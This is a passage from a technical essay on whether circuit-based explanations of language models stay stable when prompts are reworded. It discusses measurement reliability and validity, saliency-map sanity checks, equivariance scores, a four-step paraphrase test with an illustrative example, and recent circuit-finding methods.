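answer(H, e) = answer(H, e′)

for all such sets. If the answer still depends on which edges were active, the higher-level explanation has left something out. Interchanging internal states is a partial test. In the copying task, states from rare-word and common-word prompts were almost perfectly interchangeable near the output, so by that point the word frequencies hardly mattered. Earlier in the network they might have.

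Moving to a higher level can also make an explanation nearly empty. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that Woodward's criteria favour explanations at too low a level, or at so high a level that they are virtually vacuous. The explanation "The model answered 'Mary' because it identified the recipient" holds for every wording that gets the right answer, but only because it restates the task, so it would fit almost any mechanism.

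An explanation that survives rewording is informative only if some result could have counted against it. The three-step IOI procedure is more informative because it could have been wrong, and it did prove incomplete on prompts where both names occur twice.

Features and signals might offer a compromise because they are more specific than whole components and easier to describe than edges, but many have no clear description. In Franco's automated check, 63% of signals had a meaningful description in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. An explanation in words would therefore leave out most of the signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of these models.

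No level of explanation is best for every purpose. An engineer who plans to disable one connection needs to know what that connection does, even if another could take its place. Someone who wants to know whether the model will recognise the recipient in a new sentence needs to know the procedure and its limits. A common mistake in arguing from instability is to test an explanation at the level of edges and then draw a conclusion about the algorithm.

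### What a researcher may claim

The evidence can support a claim about one prompt, a template or a question. A claim about one prompt means that changing the part the explanation identifies would have changed that particular answer. A claim about a template means that the explanation also holds with other names, numbers or nouns in the same sentence frame. A claim about a question means that the explanation holds for different wordings, including some that the researcher did not use to find it.

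| Situation | Claim that the evidence can support |
|---|---|
| The answer changed | A separate explanation "on this prompt" for each wording |
| Repeated runs differ as much as rewordings do | A claim about the parts that recur, at the scope of the prompts tested |
| Different circuits work on each other's wordings | What the circuits do "for this question", but not that either is the only circuit |
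| The circuit works on its own wording but fails on another | "For this template" |
| The formats share a judgement but not an output stage | The judgement "for this question", and the output stage only for its own format |

An explanation of how a model handles a template may not hold for every prompt that fits it. For example, a circuit for addition that is averaged over many prompts can contain neurons that are inactive for a particular sum. To say what produced the answer to 36 + 59, a researcher has to test the neurons on that prompt. A precise account of that one sum also doesn't establish how the model adds in general.

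A claim made "for this question" also has to specify a level. Franco's results for GPT-2 small support the claim that a name-mover head copies the recipient's name in both name orders, but not the same claim about the signal for the second item in a pair.

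## Stability under rewording as a test of an explanation

A claim about how a model answers a question has to hold when the question is reworded, so rewording is an obvious test. How much we can conclude from the result depends on a distinction from measurement theory, which psychologists developed for tests of ability and personality.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. Repeating a measurement exposes only random errors, because a systematic error is the same every time.

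Psychologists also check reliability by giving people two versions of a test, with different questions of the same kind. Rewording a prompt is a similar check. It is stricter than running the method again, but both versions can still share an error. For example, two versions of a maths test written in difficult English may both measure reading ability. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore argued in 1959 that a good measure must also give different results for different traits. By the same logic, an explanation should change when the model does something different.

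Circuits found in real models can be reliable without being valid. Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings for subject-verb agreement in the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-1B. Two of the settings gave circuits of 24 and 25 edges with an overlap of 0.96, but each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, much as attribution scores do for words. The team replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until all of them were random. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

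Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that looks for important regions in a late layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any network. (These edges have nothing to do with the edges of a circuit.)

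The integrated gradients maps stayed similar when the team ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, but when they took the sign into account, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the outline of a bird can remain visible even if the gradients are meaningless.

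In another test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

A text method could fail in the same way. Suppose a program scores each word by how rare it is in ordinary English. Reordering a sentence would not change the scores, and replacing a word with an equally rare synonym would barely change them. The scores would therefore be stable under rewording, but they would also be the same for every model.

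Failing a randomisation test doesn't always mean a method is bad, because the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, most maps will highlight that object whatever the network has learned. A test of stability likewise needs prompts on which a good explanation and an uninformative one would differ.

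Features need a similar check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on random-weight transformers can produce features that score about as well on automated interpretability ratings as features from a trained model, possibly because a random network preserves much of its input's structure. A feature could then respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing, and it might survive any rewording that keeps that word. Repeating a stability test on a random-weight copy of the model would show how much of the stability comes from the text alone.

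### When an explanation has to be stable

An explanation has to be stable under rewording only if it claims to cover other wordings. What has to stay the same depends on the claim. If it names particular edges, those edges should matter for the other wording too. If it describes only what the circuit does, the circuit has to work on the other wording, but a new search may return different edges, so requiring high overlap between the two sets of edges would reject correct explanations.

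### Scores for exact symmetries

There are conditions under which a changed explanation is certainly a fault. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a model whose output never changes under a set of transformations G, such as shifting an image sideways. They compare the explanation of each transformed input with the original explanation and take the average:

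Inv(E, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(E(gx), E(x))

Equiv(E, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(E(gx), gE(x))

Here |G| is the number of transformations, the sums run over every g in G, and s measures similarity, usually cosine similarity. A score of 1 is perfect. Invariance is the right measure for explanations that list the concepts in an image, and equivariance is the right measure for explanations that assign scores to pixels or words.

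In the earlier example, 27 and 35 have attribution scores of 0.6 and 0.3. G contains two transformations, swapping the numbers and leaving them alone. If the scores are still 0.6 and 0.3, in that order, after the swap, their cosine similarity to the correct list, 0.3 and 0.6, is 0.8. Leaving the numbers alone gives a similarity of 1, so the equivariance score, the average of the two, is 0.9. This is high even though the attribution scores depend entirely on position, so an equivariance score needs to be compared with chance.

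For gradients, equivariance follows from the symmetry of the model. If f(gx) = f(x) for every x, and g only rearranges the inputs, differentiating both sides gives

∇f(gx) = g∇f(x)

so the gradients have to move with the inputs. A method that also uses a baseline keeps this property only if g leaves the baseline unchanged. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, gave different maps for a picture of a T-shirt and a shifted copy, although the network gave both exactly the same probability.

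The argument fails if the symmetry is only approximate. Suppose swapping two inputs changes the output by 0.01 sin(1000x), where x is one of the inputs. The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 10. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the gradients of image classifiers lost their equivariance during training, even though rotating or reflecting the images still barely changed the predictions.

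### Why paraphrases fit less well

The transformations also have to form a group, meaning that applying one after another always gives a transformation in the set, and that each can be exactly undone. Swapping two addends meets this condition, because a second swap restores the original. Paraphrasing doesn't meet it, because a paraphrase such as "What is Oslo's population?" has many paraphrases of its own, only one of which is the original question, and a long chain of paraphrases can drift away from the original meaning.

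Nobody can list every paraphrase of a question, so the average over a sample of paraphrases depends on who or what wrote them. We also have no general rule for gE(x), which specifies how word scores should carry over to a sentence with different words. Circuits whose edges have no positions avoid this second problem.

Ordinary language models don't meet the condition on the output either, even for simple swaps. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Gemma-2-2B correctly added a six-digit and a two-digit number 70% of the time when the longer number came first and 47% when it came second. The text model that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested ignores word order, so reordering could not affect its output. For a model that uses word order, the two scores can still describe how much explanations vary, but a score below 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

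### A test in four steps

A test for paraphrases has to replace the exact symmetry with comparisons:

1. **Check the answers.** Keep the prompts where the model gives the same answer to both wordings and prefers it about equally strongly. Report how many prompts this removes.
2. **Measure the ceiling and the floor.** The ceiling is the split-half overlap for one wording. The floor is the overlap between random explanations of the same size. The position of the result between them is (overlap − floor) / (ceiling − floor).
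3. **Change the question.** Make an edit that changes the meaning but no more words than the rewording did. The explanation should change more than it did under rewording.
4. **Run transfer tests.** Run each wording's circuit on the other wording, and compare the result with that of a circuit for an unrelated question.

The ceiling should come from a single, fixed model. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compares importance scores across repeated random splits into training and test data. Each split requires training a new model, so the scores can differ because the models differ. In a rewording test, the trained language model's weights stay the same and only the prompts vary.

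The new question in the third step has to require a different computation. If the original question is which of two numbers is larger, asking which is smaller is a poor choice, because the model may make the same comparison and pick the other number. It is better to ask which number is even. For a truth probe, the edit should turn a true statement into a false one. For word scores, it should change which word decides the answer.

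The fourth step also has equivalents for other explanations. A researcher can delete the highest-scoring words from each wording to see whether the model's preference falls, or test a probe on reworded statements without retraining it. In every case, the researcher should choose the wordings before seeing the results and report the worst result as well as the average.

### The test applied to two circuits

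The numbers in this example are invented. A model with 10,000 edges answers questions such as "Which is larger, 47 or 62?" for 1,000 pairs, each with one even and one odd number. The reworded version is "Of 47 and 62, the larger number is". The model gives the same answer to both versions for 900 pairs, but for 60 of these its preference is much weaker after rewording. Excluding those 60 leaves 840 pairs.

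Two methods each select 200 edges. One ranks edges by their effect on the answer. The other ranks them by how much activity they carry, regardless of the answer.

| Measurement | Ranked by effect | Ranked by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half overlap | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Overlap of random circuits | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overlap with the circuit for the rewording | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Overlap with the circuit for "Which is even, 47 or 62?" | 0.25 | 0.93 |
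| Faithfulness on the original wording | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness on the rewording | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Faithfulness of the rewording's own circuit on the rewording | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness of the "even" circuit on the rewording | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Ranking by activity gives more overlap between rewordings than ranking by effect, but that overlap is not specific to the question. When the question is reworded, the activity circuit's overlap is 99% of the way from floor to ceiling, compared with 88% for the effect circuit. When the question is replaced with a different one, the activity circuit's overlap is still 97%, while the effect circuit's drops to 35%. The activity circuit also reproduces only 15% of the model's preference, which is why it loses almost nothing in the transfer test.

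The effect circuit loses 0.05 on the reworded question and does far better there than the circuit for the "even" question. It passes the stability test if the reverse transfer works equally well. It can pass without containing every edge that the model uses, and the result applies only to this rewording.

Each step detects errors that the others miss. Treating the whole network as a circuit would give perfect overlap and faithfulness on every wording, and only the changed question would show that this circuit explains nothing specific. A test of overlap alone could reject two circuits even if each works perfectly on the other's wording.

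### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8 for a circuit's average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and want researchers to add a caveat to any circuit that falls short. Their own average was 0.56. GPT-2 small's circuit for agreement met the threshold with only a single edge, so the threshold is of little use unless readers also know the circuit's size and faithfulness.

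The overlap also treats every edge as equally important, as the team acknowledges, so it can be low even when the most important edges stay the same. Suppose two circuits share five edges that score 10 in both, and each circuit has 15 other edges that score 1. Their Jaccard overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. A weighted version, which divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones and counts a missing edge as zero, gives 50/80, or 0.63.

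The 0.8 threshold applies to resamples of one dataset, so it belongs in the second step of the test. A circuit that passes has a high ceiling, which makes a drop between wordings easier to detect. The threshold doesn't set a limit on that drop.

### A guarantee against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single circuit search with a vote over many. The program deletes each prompt with probability p, finds a circuit from the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it. If more than τ reject it, the program certifies that it doesn't belong. Otherwise the program abstains and also leaves the component out.

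The team derives a guarantee that holds for up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A changed prompt has no effect on the runs that delete it. The chance of deleting all r changed prompts is p^r, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − p^r. If the share starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the team's usual setting for images, r can be at most 1. Setting p to 0.99 raises this limit to 59, but each run uses only about one prompt in 100.

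This reasoning guarantees that a component keeps its majority, but the component can still drop out of the certified circuit. Suppose every run selects a component at first, but after we replace one prompt, the search drops the component whenever the new prompt is present. With p = 0.6, the component's share of runs falls from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% needed for certification. The theorem's conclusion that the certified decision stays the same is therefore stronger than the formula guarantees.

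The guarantee covers up to r changed prompts, including paraphrases, so it does not cover rewording a whole dataset, which changes every prompt. There is some evidence that the circuits are useful beyond the guarantee. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges. The certified image circuits also overlapped more than ordinary ones when the team repeated the search on different kinds of pictures.

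The accuracy figures for images are weaker evidence. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. But the team tested the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. Even if a circuit is good at classifying pictures that the model gets wrong, it doesn't describe what the model does with them.

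### Edges that survive every pruning setting

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) uses a similar vote to prune attribution graphs. It builds one graph for a prompt, then prunes that graph several times, each with a different combination of limits for nodes and edges. Edges that survive every time form the core. Those that survive in at least half of the versions, but not all, are "contingent", and it treats the rest as noise.

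The settings must not be nested, because if each stricter setting only removes more edges from the previous graph, the core is the same as the strictest graph. Parekh therefore combined strict node limits with lenient edge limits, and lenient node limits with strict edge limits. With nine such settings, the pruned graphs for Gemma-2-2B had an average overlap of 0.33, and the core matched a single setting's graph on only 8 of 50 prompts.

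Parekh tested the core by copying the activations of its nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as copying the activations of the nodes from all the pruned graphs. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far, and copying other nodes with about the same influence scores as the core moved it only 5% as far. Influence therefore seems to be a poor guide to a node's effect, which makes the finding that the core retains about 80% of total influence weaker evidence than the patching result.

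This method reduces one source of instability but doesn't test rewording, because the prompt never changes. All the pruned versions come from the same graph, so they share any errors in it, including its gaps in explaining attention. A researcher could build a core for each wording and use them in the four-step test.

### The best circuit among several paraphrases

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use paraphrases to find a better circuit for the original question. For each multiple-choice question, they generate nine paraphrases and use EAP-IG to find a circuit from each of the ten versions. They run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful one. Their measure of faithfulness is

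1 − min(|m − c| / |m − m′|, 1)

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer, c is the circuit's preference and m′ is the model's preference on a corrupted prompt. Unlike the usual formula, it penalises a circuit for exceeding the model's preference as much as for falling short.

On MMLU questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the selected circuits reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the network. Circuits found only from the original wording needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. If a circuit found from a paraphrase explains the original question better than the original's own circuit, much of the difference between the two circuits probably comes from search errors.

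Averaging the edge scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may give too little weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

Wu and Barez's selection method has a different weakness. The best of ten circuits may match the model's preference on one question partly by luck, and it doesn't have to work on any of the paraphrases. Running the chosen circuit on a new paraphrase would test for both problems. Wu and Barez do give some evidence against pure luck. For one IOI prompt, all the circuits shared 66 edges, although each had only 500. But the "paraphrases" for IOI were other prompts from the dataset, so the overlap shows which edges the task needs in general, not which ones remain when a single sentence is reworded.

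### Stability as a property of the model

Alan Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses stability to judge the model instead of the explanation. The method divides a task into subtasks and, for each subtask, scores every edge by how much removing it changes performance. Stability is the average rank correlation between the scores for two subtasks. Sun expects a model that uses one procedure for the whole task to generalise better than a model that uses many.

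Gemma-2-2B's circuits for adding a long and a short number differ depending on which comes first. This fits the idea, because the model's accuracy differed too. It did better with the longer number first for 23 of the 28 pairs of unequal lengths. But some accuracies were very low, down to 3% for an eight-digit number plus a six-digit one. Edge scores may differ in such cases because the model makes different errors, which is why the four-step test starts by checking the answers.

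High stability isn't always desirable. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the result, but the model's edge scores changed and its accuracy fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the result. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The edge scores changed in this case too, as they should if the model follows the order of operations. To judge whether a low correlation is a good or bad sign, a reader therefore has to know whether the parentheses can change the result.

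In a third experiment, the models judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and stability rose when they reasoned step by step before answering. The subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so the experiment measured variation between samples, as Sun acknowledges. It shows that step-by-step reasoning raised the ceiling for comparisons, but it doesn't show that the models handled different kinds of question more consistently.

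Researchers can use stability to judge a model only if they have a trustworthy method for finding circuits. To judge an explanation by its stability, they need to know whether the model behaves consistently.

### Real differences that averaging hides

Any explanation can be made stable by averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the average over all transformations,

(1/|G|) Σ E(gx)

is always invariant, however poor the original method is. They add that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model itself is invariant.

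If a model uses edge A for one wording and edge B for another, averaging the edge scores across wordings gives each edge half its score for both. The resulting explanation is perfectly stable but wrong for each wording. High faithfulness wouldn't reveal the problem, since a circuit found on a mixture of two unrelated tasks can work on both. Keeping only the edges that matter for both wordings would leave nothing in this case, and it can also leave out too much when the model uses the same mechanism throughout, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task.

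Stability is weaker evidence for an explanation when the explanation was selected for being stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future search programs could penalise edges whose effects vary between prompts. Such a program would favour edges that matter for every prompt and tend to drop those that matter for only one wording. High overlap between the circuits it finds would then partly reflect the penalty, so researchers would have to test the circuits on wordings that the program had not used.

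*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes separate scores for several kinds of consistency, which can be combined. One requirement is that equivalent inputs, such as a height in inches and the same height in centimetres, receive consistent attribution. A combined score could be high even if an explanation failed that requirement, so the separate scores are more informative.

Averaged over equal numbers of questions about the first and last objects in a list, the faithfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's first-object circuit would be about 0.54. A mediocre circuit for all positions could have the same average as a good circuit for just one. Averaging over wordings can likewise hide whether an explanation works moderately well for all of them or well for only some.
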